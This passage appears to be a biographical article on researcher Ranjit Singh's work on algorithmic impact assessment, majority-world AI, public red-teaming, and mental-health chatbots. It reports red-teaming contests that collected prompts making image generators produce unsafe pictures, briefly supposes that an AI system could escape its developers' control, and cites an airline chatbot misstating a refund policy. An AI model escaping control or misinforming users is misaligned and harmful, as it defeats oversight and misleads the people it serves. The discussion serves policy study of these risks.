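The group's survey of regulations stops in June 2021, and some of its criticisms apply to drafts that have since changed. The group faulted the European Union's draft AI Act for relying heavily on developers to certify themselves. The act adopted in 2024 added a requirement that public bodies and some private organizations assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use many high-risk systems, and report the results to a regulator. This is closer to the outside forum that the group wanted. The act's obligations take effect in stages over several years. In the United States, the group criticized the Algorithmic Accountability Act for letting companies decide whether to publish their assessments. That bill has returned to Congress several times without becoming law. As of 2026, there is still no common international model for these assessments.

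## How did he become director, and what does he work on now?

Singh became director of AI on the Ground sometime after April 2025, though no public announcement gives the date. On April 8, 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published an essay he had co-written, with a biography that listed him as a senior researcher. A later Knight biography lists him as director and senior researcher as his previous post. Data & Society's current profile also lists him as director, and no source from late 2026 shows a newer change.

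His predecessor was very likely Jacob Metcalf, whose outdated Knight biography still names him as leader. Data & Society now lists Metcalf as an affiliate, a former senior researcher, and the founder and chief operating officer of Eloso Intelligence. The staff list in Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes both men but gives no job titles, so it doesn't show which of them was in charge that year.

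After his postdoctoral post, Singh was a researcher and then a senior researcher before becoming director. Data & Society launched its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023, according to its *Press & Announcements*. The 2021 works had set out what an impact assessment should contain, and the lab was meant to develop methods for doing one. Metcalf founded the lab and Singh did qualitative research for it, according to an earlier Data & Society biography. By 2025 Meg Young was leading the lab, which published accounts of its pilots and a toolkit for conducting assessments.

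The Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, lists Singh as a fellow in its 2022–2023 and 2023–2024 cohorts. It also helped fund his later research on testing AI.

### The majority world

Singh's main project as a researcher was about living with data and AI in the "majority world", a name for the Global South that stresses that most people live there. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Ranjit Singh on Leveraging Big Data and AI-based Interventions*, he argues for the term because technology companies and researchers tend to consider these populations last, even though they are most of the world's possible users.

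In September 2022 he published *A Primer on AI in/from the Majority World* with the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute and Rigoberto Lara Guzmán, a colleague at Data & Society. Its subtitle describes the majority world as "an empirical site and a standpoint". A researcher who studies delivery drivers in Nairobi but asks only the questions that seemed important in Boston is treating the majority world as a site but not as a standpoint.

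Some of those questions are about design. In *Ordinary Ethics of Governing AI*, Singh (2024) noted that scholars in the global north mostly discuss bias, fairness and transparency, which designers can try to address in the tool itself. Scholars in and from the global south have written more about dignity, labor, extraction and sovereignty. A fairer loan-scoring program would help with bias, for example, but a government could still object that a foreign company holds its citizens' financial records.

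In December 2022, Singh, Guzmán and Patrick Davison followed the primer with *Parables of AI in/from the Majority World*, an anthology of stories. Singh approaches such stories by asking how people tell their stories to AI, which they do when they fit their lives into the boxes on a form. He also asks how AI tells stories about people, which happens when a system classifies them, for example as refugees or suspected cheats.

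*Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024), which Singh edited with Jenna Burrell and Davison, examines the vocabulary of governments that rely on data. In its essay on "public interest", Anne Washington and Joanne Cheung warn against treating it as a single thing. A camera network might help most of a city recover stolen cars while the police use it to repeatedly stop people in one neighborhood. Calling the network a public good would hide that conflict.

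### Ordinary ethics

Singh wrote the 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research organization. He took the phrase "ordinary ethics" from the anthropologist Veena Das, who looks for morality in everyday judgments more than in universal principles. Applying the idea to AI means studying how people decide what to tell a system and what to do when it is wrong about them.

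One of his stories is about Kenya, where many Somalis fled to refugee camps after civil war broke out in Somalia in 1991. Kenyans living nearby often entered the camps too, because refugees could get food aid, schooling and medical care that locals could not. From the late 2000s the UN refugee agency fingerprinted people registered there, including Kenyan children, and later shared the database with the Kenyan government.

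When those children grew up and applied for national identity cards, the government found their fingerprints in the refugee database and rejected their applications. The law had no procedure for such cases. An estimated 40,000 people in the database were Kenyan citizens, and an adult without a card could do very little in Kenya. Some of them went to court and eventually got their cards.

Singh draws three questions from stories like this one:

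- **Mandatory data:** What must people hand over to take part in ordinary life?
- **Data-driven delegation:** Which decisions do officials leave to computers?
- **Backend work:** How much effort must people put in to make the system fit their lives?

For the Kenyans, backend work included gathering documents and suing the government.

An engineer would call little of this AI, since it is just a fingerprint match and a rule. Singh answers that the distinction matters little to the person at the counter. He is right about that person's experience but less so about the remedy, because an official can delete one wrong entry from a database, while a developer can't reliably remove one error from a language model. He recommends requiring less data, letting people opt out without losing services, and giving them a way to challenge decisions, all of which is still sensible for both kinds of system.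 In Kenya, a way to challenge decisions would have helped most.

### Testing AI with the public

Most of Singh's recent writing is about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail so that its owner can fix it. The practice comes from the military and computer security. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, developers and governments adopted it for generative AI, which produces text and images.

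In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required red-teaming of some powerful models. The same month, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) published a policy brief whose title states its argument, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues published the full study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, in February 2025. It drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. Singh led the Data & Society team, and Borhane Blili-Hamelin led a team from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit. The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference, where visitors tried to break models from leading developers. The alliance had helped host it, so the researchers were partly studying the work of one of their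 own organizations, but they still report plenty of criticism of the event.

Two months later, in *Experimental Publics*, Metcalf, Singh and Blili-Hamelin (2025) used the same research to ask what role the public should have in governing AI.

### What the public adds

A general-purpose model is hard to test because its developers can't foresee everything people will do with it. For this reason, one organizer, whom the report calls Luke, wanted community college students to take part. Each college's area has its own industries and odd problems. One might have loggers who are also metalworkers and a coast that is eroding. A few dozen employees in San Francisco are unlikely to think of testing for such combinations.

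Experts also can't decide on their own what counts as a failure. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Observers generally blamed a hidden fix that added words about diversity to users' requests so that pictures of CEOs, for example, wouldn't always show white men. The fix made sense for CEOs but was absurd for Nazi soldiers. People disagreed about what the model should have done in general, and better engineering would not have resolved that.

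Metcalf, Singh and Blili-Hamelin connect this to an American argument of the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought modern life had become too complicated for ordinary citizens to have an informed opinion on every public question, so experts should do most of the governing. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts who never hear what people need will eventually serve only a few people. He thought people who share a problem can organize around it and judge the experts' findings, even if they couldn't have done the research themselves.

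The three authors lean toward Dewey, though they describe the two positions as points on a spectrum. They call the temporary groups that form around AI testing "experimental publics", and they distinguish two things such groups can provide:

- **Instrumental feedback** helps developers improve a system. Adversarial Nibbler, a contest that began in July 2023, collected prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures, and developers could use the results as test data.
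- **Deliberative feedback** is public argument about whether and how people should use the technology. At a February 2024 event in Greenwood, a neighborhood of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants combined testing with discussion of how AI might be useful in Black communities. One exercise was to plan the launch of a business with a language model.

Through deliberation, people can raise complaints that testing would miss. Many artists object that companies trained image generators on their work without consent or payment. As in the "specification dilemma", the harm can occur without a malfunction, so the three authors think "safety" is too narrow a heading for AI policy.

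### What participation fails to achieve

Public events usually come too late to change much. Participants test a model that a company has already built, and had no say in whether to build it or what to train it on. Singh and colleagues compare this with flagging posts on social media, where a person's concern ends up as a label in a dataset.

Testers also rarely learn whether their work made any difference. David, a contract red-teamer, heard that the developers might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters, but never found out whether they did. Even a willing developer may struggle to fix what testers find, because no software patch permanently removes a bad tendency from a model. Jasmine, who trains models, said she could change a model's data but couldn't see how customers used the model. Customers who could see the harm often didn't know how to fix it.

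Some participants also had doubts. Zuri, a community college student at DEF CON, liked the idea of shifting power but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data". A participant in Greenwood thought the event had overwhelmed beginners, and compared it to feeding caviar to a baby. Metcalf, Singh and Blili-Hamelin concede in a note that it is still an open question whether anything lasting comes out of a weekend event.

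Singh and colleagues want companies to disclose more of what red teams find and to act on it. They also propose a "reasonable expectation of safety" test for complaints about AI. The test is whether someone used a system as its maker intended and expected to be safe, and whether the public would consider that expectation reasonable.

Their example is Jake Moffatt, who booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable. The test works well here because the mistake was clear and the loss was financial. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot that gave someone poor advice about a divorce.

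### What specialists would answer

Gavin, who works in cybersecurity, said his colleagues dislike hearing tests of fairness or ethics called "red-teaming." To many of them, typing prompts into a chatbot is closer to penetration testing, which looks for weak points in one system, whereas a proper red team also examines the organization's staff and procedures. Singh and his colleagues mostly agree, and want AI red teams to examine how companies build and release models.

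Evaluation researchers have a more serious complaint. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) found that earlier exercises differed in purpose, methods and what happened to the results. They concluded that red-teaming can be valuable, but that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", precautions that look reassuring but do little. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) accepts that evaluators need well-designed, repeatable tests, but calls for equal attention to the people who do the work and their working conditions.

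Suppose visitors to an event find 40 failures in 4,000 attempts on one model and 20 failures in 500 attempts on another. The first model has more failures but a lower failure rate, 1% compared with 4%. Even those rates mean little if the more skilled visitors happened to choose the second model. To compare the two, an evaluator would need a repeatable test that gives both models the same prompts and scores their answers in the same way.

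Paras, who works on responsible AI, described a way to combine the two kinds of testing. A red team finds something strange, other people look for similar cases, and staff define a category of harm and then measure how often it occurs. "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe," he said. He compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID test, because a positive result probably means a problem but a negative one is not reassuring.

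This division of labor seems right because the public is good at finding new kinds of failure and specialists are better at counting them. But someone still has to choose what to count first, and Paras pointed out that every other problem then has to wait. That choice is a strong reason to keep the public involved after the event.

*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* reaches a similar conclusion on scientific grounds. It addresses common worries that participatory research is subjective, unreliable or hard to generalize from, and identifies five parts of a quantitative evaluation that the public can improve, including measurement and interpretation.

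Singh and his co-authors are warier of standardization. They consider best practices essential but quote Gregory Fontenot, a former director of a US military school for red-teamers, who liked to point out that the Titanic followed best practices too. That is a good reason to keep searching after a model has passed the standard tests, but it gives a regulator no way to tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's.

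Experts should clearly lead on some dangers. A volunteer can't judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and publishing a successful prompt could help somebody use it. The report acknowledges the risk of publishing and suggests following the practice in computer security, where researchers privately warn a system's owner and allow time for a fix before going public.

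### AI safety and existential risk

Singh's clearest statements on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, are in the report he wrote with six others. They think much public discussion after ChatGPT wrongly treated AI as an outside force attacking society, with extinction as the most extreme version. They prefer the usual STS view that technology and society shape each other, and call AI and society "co-constitutive".

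They use "AI safety" broadly, to cover issues from privacy and bias to the spread of weapons. They also note a concern among officials and civil society groups, including Data & Society, that government safety agencies might put theoretical risks ahead of existing harms.

The authors don't estimate the chance of extinction or argue that it can't happen, and neither does Singh in his own public statements. Their framing doesn't settle whether it could happen, since a system built from society's data could still escape its developers' control. In his 2024 Carnegie essay, Singh mentions the safety of large models only briefly, as a recent addition to a debate that he thinks focuses too much on designing better tools.

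### Chatbots and mental health

Since 2025 Singh has also studied people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. *Artificial intelligence is mental* (Vecchione and Singh, 2025), a commentary he wrote with his colleague Briana Vecchione, covers these users, the effect on therapists' jobs, and regulation.

In *AI is Mental* (2025), a blog post about the article, the two explain that many of the people they spoke to valued a chatbot that was always available and never judged them. It also helped them put their feelings into words. But the support could seem shallow when the chatbot forgot what they had said, and a good therapist will sometimes challenge a patient instead of agreeing. Users can also be hurt when a company changes its product. Some users of Replika, a companion app, had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots and grieved when the chatbots' behavior suddenly changed.

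The authors worry that therapists will end up reviewing transcripts and stepping in when the software fails. They also argue that no machine can provide the patient attention that real care requires. Interviews can't establish that, nor can they show whether users get better or worse, which would take clinical trials. Comparing chatbots to a good therapist also sets a high standard, because many people who use chatbots at night have no therapist to call.

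Singh has taken this research to regulators and the public. In September 2025 he and Livia Garofalo, another colleague, argued in the magazine *Undark* that chatbots need guardrails to protect users' mental health. That December he, Vecchione, Garofalo and Meryl Ye submitted a comment to the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to handle mental health devices that use generative AI. Data & Society says the comment drew on research, then still in progress, into how people use chatbots for support.

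### AI in scientific work

According to Data & Society, Singh is now studying how AI tools change scientists' reasoning, what they accept as evidence, and who answers for the results. Suppose a biologist asks an AI system to summarize what 1,000 papers say about a protein. She has to decide how many of the papers to check herself, and a journal has to decide whether she has checked enough. If the summary is wrong, it may be unclear whether the biologist, the journal or the software company is responsible. The institute's profile of Singh doesn't include any findings yet.
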